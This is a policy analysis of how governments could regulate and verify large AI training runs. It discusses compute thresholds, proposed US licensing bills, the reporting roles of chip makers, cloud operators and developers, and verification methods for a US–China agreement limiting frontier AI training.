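None of these rules requires a licence to train. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Utah's HB 286 would have used the 10²⁶ threshold and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The United Kingdom has no threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers.

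The choice between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's 10²⁶ strongly affects which models are covered. According to their developers, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates, which Rahman uses, are 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If those estimates are right, three of the four models exceed the EU threshold and none reaches California's, although GPT-5 was among the strongest models of 2025.

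### Bills that would require a licence

The clearest US licensing proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) puts the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ operations, though this is a secondary report.

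Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies instead of individual training runs. Her National AI Charter Act, which is still only a framework, would require them to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter would establish who is responsible, but it would not give the government notice that a particular run was about to start.

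Other proposals let a run proceed unless someone intervenes. The FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

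| Proposal | Permission needed in advance | Who could stop a model | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | To develop, distribute or deploy | New federal department | Reportedly, models above 10²⁵ operations |
| National AI Charter Act | To operate as an AI company and to release high-risk systems | New charter authority, or Congress for the largest companies | AI companies, which it does not define |
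| FRONTIER Act | None | Commerce secretary | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Department of Homeland Security | Systems with over $100 million of training compute and $500 million of revenue |
| Anthropic's draft | None | Federal judge | Very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending |

An emergency power is of little use against a run the government doesn't know about. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that a company offers to others, but the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform, began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

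None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Cappelletti thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bipartisan support seems stronger for disclosure than for licensing. The SAFE AI Act, outlined by two Democrats and a Republican, would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

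Federal law may override some of the state thresholds. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. A redraft announced in November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### What three firms could report about one run

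Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and its H100s average 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit format. Each chip contributes:

9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 7.78 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP

The run therefore takes about 32,500 H100s. The earlier figure of 6,500 was a minimum, because it was based on peak speed in 8-bit format. The run would use 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The chips would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling.

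Nvidia would know that it had sold the chips, and probably where a large cloud company planned to install them. The order would be about 1% of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025, so it would not stand out. Nvidia would not know which customer was renting the chips, or when. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could complete four such runs a year, or about 20 over five years, so a licence attached to the sale could not be specific to any one run.

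The cloud company would know the customer's account, when the reservation began and how many chips it covered. It could probably tell from the power draw that the customer was training a model, but it could estimate the size of the run only much more roughly. The chips could have done 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak 16-bit speed and twice that in 8-bit format.

Suppose a developer understates a run that used 10²⁶ FLOP over 70 million chip-hours, with the chips averaging 40% of peak speed. A claim of 10²⁵ FLOP would imply an average of only 4%, which is hard to believe of a customer paying for that much chip time. A claim of 9 × 10²⁵ would imply 36%, and nobody could disprove that from a bill. Operators' records are therefore good evidence that a large run took place, but they don't reliably show whether it crossed a threshold.

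**The developer.** Only the developer can calculate the figure directly. Rahman gives the standard formula, in which N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that it trains on:

C = 6 × N × D

The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass about four, so training a model with one trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer chooses the parameter and token counts before the run starts, so it can report the planned size in advance. The developer is also the only one of the three that knows the model's purpose and which safety tests it will run.

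| Firm | Before the run | After the run | What it cannot report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Number of chips sold, buyer and probably the site | Nothing more | The customer, the timing and the run itself |
| Operator | Customer and number of chips reserved | Chip-hours, power draw and probable type of work | The exact FLOP and the purpose |
| Developer | Planned FLOP, purpose and planned tests | Actual FLOP and test results | Nothing relevant, if it is honest |

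Rules based on the size of a site can easily miss this run. Its cluster has a peak speed of about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in 16-bit format, a third of the level at which the 2023 order required a report on the cluster itself. A pending bill, H.R. 9183, would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A site that hosted only this run might draw more or less than 50 megawatts once cooling was included. Even if the site had to report, its annual environmental return would not mention the run.

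### Reliance on the developer's own figures

Ansari finds that the US, EU and UK approaches all relied on developers' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to check the figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs. Ansari still thinks the US order showed that compute-based reporting was administratively workable. Nobody has tested such reporting on a developer with a strong reason to lie.

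Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies had growing incentives to obscure their results and that governments had no robust system of spot checks. Penalties may not make up for the lack of checks. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 1% of the compute bill in the example, although a large company would also worry about its reputation and any later investigation.

Outside evaluators could do more than operators to confirm a training run's exact compute total. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to review by independent organisations, and Anthropic's draft would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator with access to the training logs could recalculate the total from the formula, but it is unclear whether either proposal would guarantee that access.

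A developer that owns its data centres has no separate operator to check it. Jayapal's framework would prevent this by letting a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Breaking up Google just to obtain a second set of records would be drastic, so the proposal must be justified mainly by its other aim, limiting the power of large technology companies.

### Reinforcement learning, inference and falling compute needs

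Developers usually build a model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict a very large body of data. Later stages refine it, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. If a law counted only pre-training compute, a developer could use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and stay below a 10²⁶ threshold, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

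Ansari points out that current thresholds may miss fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of another. A legislature can cover fine-tuning by counting all the compute that goes into changing a model. The regulator then has to add up work that may be spread over many months and several operators. It also needs a rule for models that build on other models.

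Inference is harder to include because most of it happens after training. Rahman cites research finding that using extra compute for inference can have the same effect as more training. A model below the threshold might therefore match one above it by using more compute on each answer. An operator's records would include that compute, but a training threshold would not.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, in two opposite ways. Pre-training methods become about three times more efficient each year, according to research that Rahman cites. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below California's threshold despite having the same abilities. The largest runs also keep growing. Spending on frontier training rises about 3.5 times a year and compute per dollar about 1.37 times, which implies that compute grows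 nearly fivefold each year, so more developers will cross any fixed threshold. One review recommends raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The higher threshold would exempt some developers, but it would also miss more of the efficient models.

The Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million of training compute, priced at US cloud rates, partly avoids the second problem. If compute per dollar keeps improving at the same rate, $100 million will buy nearly five times as much compute in five years, so the threshold in FLOP will rise without a new law. The dollar threshold doesn't address the first problem, because more efficient training methods make the same model cheaper to train. It is also practical because cloud companies already bill in dollars.

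Tests of company size, like those in the Utah bill and Anthropic's draft, depend less on how much compute a model needs. A company with $500 million of AI revenue remains covered if its next model needs less compute, as long as its models still count as very large. Such tests would miss a well-funded newcomer with no revenue unless they also counted research spending, as Anthropic's draft does. An operator could not apply these tests using only its own records.

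A threshold in FLOP or dollars is more useful for deciding whom to question than for judging how dangerous a model is, which it does not measure. Setting it too high or too low by a factor of two or three does limited harm when it is used to decide whom to question.

### Remedies for runs split among small sites

In modelling that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, Rahman finds that a developer could split a large run among many small sites at extra cost. A rule that targets only large data centres could miss such a run.

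Under cluster registration, owners would have to register any group of connected chips above a certain size. The threshold would have to be far lower than the one in the 2023 order, so many more owners would be covered. Rahman would base registration on memory as well as speed, because memory limits the size of model a site can train. This would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half, while still exempting research workstations and single AI servers.

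Tracking chips through a registry and the location checks described earlier would work better against a split training run than against a concentrated one, because splitting is less efficient and takes more chips in total. Neither tracking nor offline licensing would cover many of the chips already in use.

Whistleblower protection needs no new hardware. A split run requires people to buy, install and maintain equipment in many places, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling but not of unauthorised training. The Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

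| Remedy | Rated effect against companies and other private groups | Rated effect against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements. For domestic licensing, the relevant column is the one on private groups, because a national regulator mainly supervises companies.

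Developers are also more likely to evade a stricter rule. Rahman thinks that the extra cost of splitting a run is unattractive at present, but that developers might pay it if regulation became a bottleneck. A company has little reason to split a $140 million run across many sites to avoid filing a notification, but much more reason to do so to avoid a refusal or a long delay. A notification rule can therefore work with weaker detection than a licensing rule.

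### Who should have the duty

The developer should have the main duty, whether the government chooses notification, reporting or licensing. Only the developer knows that it is planning a run, and it can report the size without further measurement. The government can penalize frontier developers directly because they are few, well known and rich. The duty also still applies if the developer rents chips abroad. This matters because 32,500 H100s are only about 1% of the compute that Epoch AI's ownership data attributes to smaller firms and unknown owners.

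Operators should also have to report any customer that rents enough chips for a run above the threshold. The trigger should be the number of chips and the length of the rental, not what the operator knows about the work. The 6,500-chip floor would flag some customers whose work is much smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the regulator could ask them about their work. If the law requires a licence, the operator can check for it before providing the chips.

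Upstream records are useful as a cross-check, mostly on developers that own their chips. If sales records showed that a company had bought 500,000 H100s, and the company had reported no training runs to the government, a regulator would have good reason to ask questions. But the records would not show whether the company had hidden a large run. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 2% of that. Only the company's logs, an evaluator or an employee could reveal it.

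The operator's duty would probably need a new statute in the United States. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, but most of the leading developers are American. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the duty to domestic customers at frontier scale. The duty would still conflict with the Stored Communications Act, so an agency could not easily extend it alone. Congress could write an exception limited to the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates.

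## Verifying an international agreement on AI

Governments impose export controls and training licences on companies. In an international agreement, governments make promises to one another, and the government that supervises the companies may itself want to cheat. If the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size, Washington would have little reason to trust a Chinese regulator's report that every company was complying. Beijing would have the same doubts about an American report and about any security feature in an Nvidia chip.

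*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls the party that must show its compliance the "prover" and the party that checks it the "verifier". In an agreement between rival governments, each is both. The verifier has to establish that declared sites are used only for permitted work and that no undeclared sites are large enough to matter. The trade-off argument helps little with undeclared sites because it assumes a firm that the law can bind. A cloud company can report on its customers and a chip maker on its sales, but nobody reports on an undeclared data centre.

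### Three problems and where they arise

Koopmanschap and Barten start from an agreement that sets a compute threshold and puts every group of chips that could exceed it under a control regime. They divide enforcement into three problems. The last column of the table gives the crudest remedy available if finer checks fail.

| Problem | How a violation happens | Where a control can act | Last resort |
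|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from the control regime | A monitored site trains a forbidden model | Downstream, at the data centre | Cut the site's power |
| Uncontrolled acquisition | New chips go to an unmonitored site | Upstream, at fabrication, memory and packaging | Halt chip production |
| Hidden capacity | The owner never declared chips it already had | Nowhere, until someone finds the chips | None |

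To prevent escape, inspectors would work at the sites, supported by cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of some of the declared work. To prevent uncontrolled acquisition, they would follow each new chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider both sets of measures technically sufficient today, largely because of the last resorts, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

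Both problems also stay manageable if the threshold falls. Inspectors monitor and track each chip individually, so much the same method works whether a violation needs 100,000 chips or 1,000, although enforcement becomes more expensive as more people become able to commit one. Hidden capacity becomes a harder problem, because inspectors have to find the chips first and smaller sites are harder to find.

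### Why detection fails first

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate its floor area at roughly 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

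The main evidence for a limit of about 10 megawatts is a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. This is a single open study with very few small sites, and nobody was trying to hide the data centres it covered. Intelligence agencies may do better.

How much the limit matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If H100s average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, as in the earlier licensing example, 10,000 of them perform:

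10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At that rate, a site at the edge of what satellites can reliably find could train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
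| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Proposed bans on AI training set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, while the strictest draft they compare sets the limit at 10²⁴. Satellites would be adequate for verifying the higher limit, since a site too small for them to find would need at least eight years to exceed it. But satellites would miss sites that could exceed the lower limit in days or weeks. A higher limit is easier to verify, but it permits more powerful models.

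The limit would probably have to fall over time. If the compute needed for a given ability drops to a third each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips for a month today will need about 3,300 in a year and 1,100 in two years. Newer chips also make runs harder to detect by satellite, because satellites detect buildings and heat, and a more efficient chip does more work per megawatt.

Other methods help but have similar limits. A 10-megawatt load appears in utility records, but it could come from a factory, hospital campus or cryptocurrency mine instead of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site in the first group, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, but the second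 group is far too large. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

### Chips that already exist

Tracking production cannot account for chips that companies bought before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hundreds of thousands to millions of the chips in Epoch AI's ownership data have no known owner, and that roughly a million would likely remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced what they could. If those million chips were all in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

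That is only an upper bound on how large a hidden cluster could be. Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary small data centres whose owners would declare them if the law required it. Smuggled chips are more worrying because, as Barnett notes, they may leave no formal records for investigators. The earlier estimates of smuggling into China suggest that the two governments would start with very different ideas of what China should declare.

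*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world's stock, so growing sales will not remove it. Suppose that 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, stays hidden. Those chips can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, they will be less than 0.2% of it two years later but will still be able to do the same run in the same time.

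The reply is right for a rule with a fixed threshold. It is weaker if the concern is falling behind a rival, because 200,000 old chips are less useful to a violator once permitted projects have millions of better ones. An agreement that bans large runs altogether depends most heavily on finding old chips, because it allows no frontier projects that would reduce a violator's advantage.

### The MIRI draft agreement

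Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would cover even new models somewhat smaller than DeepSeek-V3, but people could keep using existing models.

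The draft's main downstream measure is chip consolidation:

1. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters may have to move their chips and use them remotely.
2. Within 120 days, each country finds and consolidates these clusters, and submits a register with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
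3. A technical body checks the process through inspections and documents, and has to approve transfers of chips in advance.
4. Broken chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, so nobody can hide a chip by reporting that it failed.

The limit of 16 H100s is based on the FLOP limits. At half of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would affect few individuals and make an illegal run on one unregistered cluster very slow. To discourage people from splitting a run over many such clusters, the definition also includes limits on memory and the speed of connections between machines.

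The register is hard to verify because it covers clusters about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find. Scher and colleagues expect sites of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult. For small sites, the draft relies on each country's own police powers, sales records and interviews with people who build data centres. These tools should work well when a company hides chips from its government, but poorly when the government helps the company hide them.

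For that case, the draft adds intelligence gathering and "challenge" inspections, which a country can demand at a site it finds suspicious. An Executive Council made up of the United States and China approves these inspections, and its proactive decisions need consensus. On their own, these two rules would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, which would make challenge inspections much less useful. Negotiators would need an explicit exception to prevent this.

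Upstream, inspectors would monitor the production of memory and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly. Countries would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Sales of chips between members would be approved by default. Sales of chipmaking equipment would require the Council's consensus, so China and the United States would each be accepting the other's veto over its purchases of these machines.

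The draft also restricts research that would make models more capable or undermine verification, to keep the compute needed for dangerous abilities from falling. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal violations. Controls on chips, wherever they are placed, cannot replace these restrictions. If the restrictions failed, the rest of the agreement would become steadily harder to enforce.

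### The RAND and Oxford reports

Baker and colleagues do not propose a particular treaty. They ask how countries could verify almost any rule about the models, data and code behind work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Their methods are therefore not designed for MIRI's 10²⁴ limit, which 1,000 H100s could reach in one month. They describe six methods, which they call layers of verification (a different use of the word from the layers of the supply chain):

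- security features inside the chips, which sign a record of what each chip ran
- taps that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with checks on declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by each country

The sensors have to be combined with other checks. The operator declares each job, along with its model, data and code. Trusted computers then re-run randomly chosen segments of the declared work to check whether they produce the claimed results. Finally, the verifier uses the sensors to estimate the site's total work, subtracts the declared jobs, and looks for a large remainder.

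Small errors in that estimate can hide a large run. If the verifier can measure the work of a site with 100,000 H100s only to within 5%, the work of up to 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. A verifier would need either precise measurements or another method that fails in a different way.

Baker and colleagues argue that each method could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that using several provides redundancy. If six methods were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But the case for redundancy is much weaker for chips hidden before the agreement began. Taps and sensors can monitor only machines that inspectors know about, and security features help only if the hidden chips have them. Inspectors would mainly have to rely on the three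 methods based on people, with satellite images as a supplement. Three independent methods with the same 50% chance would catch a violation 88% of the time, but these three are probably not independent, since a government that can frighten staff into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, is broader in scope. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, describes it as a study of five families of possible agreements and how countries might verify them. According to IAPS's summary of the same title, the report's conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions; IAPS staff contributed to the report. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Oxford report is the only one of these three to include chip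 factory inspections as a distinct measure, although the MIRI draft also has inspectors monitor production.

| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would verify | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Rules on work using thousands of chips for months | Five families of agreements |
| Upstream measures | Export controls on chips and equipment; tracking from fabrication; halts to untracked production | Production tracking; security features built into chips | Production tracking; factory inspections |
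| Downstream measures | Consolidation of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; inspectors; approval of medium-sized runs | Network taps; sensors; re-running declared work | Inspectors and cameras; devices on and off the chip; licences for chips; approval before training |
| Search for hidden capacity | Satellites; power records; intelligence; whistleblowers; challenge inspections | Whistleblowers; interviews; intelligence; satellites as a supplement | Satellites and aircraft; power records; whistleblowers; human intelligence |

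All three combine upstream and downstream measures instead of relying on only one kind. Tracking chip production would be pointless if nobody monitored the data centres where the chips end up, and inspecting data centres would miss any chip that went elsewhere. The three differ on how small a cluster is worth controlling.

Other proposals rely more heavily on audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that sets a compute threshold. Above it, an international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. Auditors could learn far more about a declared developer than from any sensor, but they would not find developers who had not declared themselves.

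### Chips that one side designed

Features inside the chip are more useful for domestic regulation than for agreements between rivals. The US government can require Nvidia to build a reliable meter. But a Chinese inspector has to consider whether Nvidia left American laboratories a way to falsify it, and a Chinese company using the same chip has to consider whether it reports to Washington. Americans have the same concerns about Huawei's chips and Beijing.

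Hardware security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite cases in which lone researchers with small budgets broke major companies' protections, and a tally by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies. Engineers can rarely repair flaws in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Putting the checking in separate devices avoids some of these problems. Baker and colleagues present this as an additional approach, since they think features inside the chip could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. Both countries could use the same open design, watch each other manufacture it, and take apart a random sample to check that nobody had added anything. This seems a much more promising basis for trust than asking one country to accept the other's chips. Inspectors could also attach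 some of the devices to existing hardware. The current probes described earlier, which researchers tested in 2026, are a small step toward such devices. However, Baker and colleagues think dishonest countries could probably get around both kinds of hardware until research is much further along.

Ansari also finds that the hardware features a treaty most needs, such as compute meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. But he argues that a device only has to reveal tampering reliably, not prevent it, which is the standard the IAEA uses for nuclear material. This standard makes sense between governments that can inspect the device and retaliate, but it offers less protection if a country can finish a forbidden training run before the next inspection.

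If a chip refuses to run without permission, whoever grants permission can shut down a rival's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest letting each country license its own chips while the other observes every licence. The observer would learn about violations but could not stop them, so the agreement would depend on how it responded.

### Secrets

The more a verifier learns, the more convincing verification becomes, but the more reason the party being verified has to refuse. Under the RAND scheme, developers would declare their model weights, training data and code, which are their most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as showing one country that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

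One possible solution is a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies the computers and guards them against tampering, and the prover controls the building and everything that leaves it. The prover loads its model, the verifier's tests run on it, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the cluster. The verifier therefore learns little about the model, and the prover cannot alter the test. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools of this kind could make governance credible without exposing what states and firms want to protect. Nobody has yet shown that these tools would satisfy two hostile intelligence agencies.

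The location of data centres is less sensitive, though it would be useful to someone planning an attack. Scher and colleagues count this partly as an advantage, because other countries could more easily disable chips kept in a few places if a member broke the agreement. A government asked to put its computing in a few known places may not see this as an advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. In 1991 they signed START I, a treaty limiting those weapons. It took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Military data centres are a harder case, and Barnett thinks governments may refuse to include them.

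### Chip production outside the agreement

Production tracking works only at factories that inspectors can enter. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect secret factories to be a problem soon, because a plant that makes frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide. If the threshold fell so low that simpler chips were enough, a secret factory might become possible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

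Known factories outside the agreement are a more immediate concern. The chips Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. If China joined, the agreement would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as in Taiwan and South Korea. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the two governments would also have to settle whose inspectors could work there. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address sovereignty.

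If China stayed out, its chip production would make the agreement worthless for limiting frontier AI. A smaller country that stayed out would matter less at first, since the members could refuse to sell it chips or the machines to make them. The United States now uses the same upstream control against China, and in both cases a long-term weakness is that the control rewards anyone who develops a substitute.

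### Whether delay makes restraint harder

In August 2026 Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argued that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Chips keep spreading to smaller owners, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile them in advance. Training methods also improve, cutting the compute needed to reach a given ability by an estimated 3 to 60 times a year. If somebody trains a dangerous model before an agreement exists, inspectors can no longer concentrate on large training sites, because a few chips can run the finished model and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

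The evidence for the individual trends is good, but nobody has measured the point at which restraint becomes impossible. Barnett acknowledges that there is no clear point of no return and treats this as a reason to act early. Ownership trends are also less one-sided than the argument implies, since the US hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Barnett answers that a growing number of chips outside the large companies can be dangerous even if those chips' share is falling, a point that also applies to the installed stock.

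The one real advantage of waiting is better verification technology. But the chip features a treaty needs most are years away from widespread use, and Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated over about the same period. If governments wait for perfect tools, those tools may cover too few of the world's chips.

Researchers also disagree about what verification is for. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, so they would restrict research as well as compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can keep a fixed amount of compute out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread. On that view, a detection limit of 10,000 H100s is less damaging, because a violator with that many chips would usually be well behind the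 largest permitted projects.

Some preparations would be useful on either view and would not commit anyone to a ban. Barnett recommends that governments identify existing stocks of chips, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and encourage small customers to rent compute instead of buying chips. He also suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major data centres. The AI talks the two countries began in autumn 2026 would be a natural place to propose this. Each government could check the other's list against its own satellite images and learn how well its methods work before having to rely on them.
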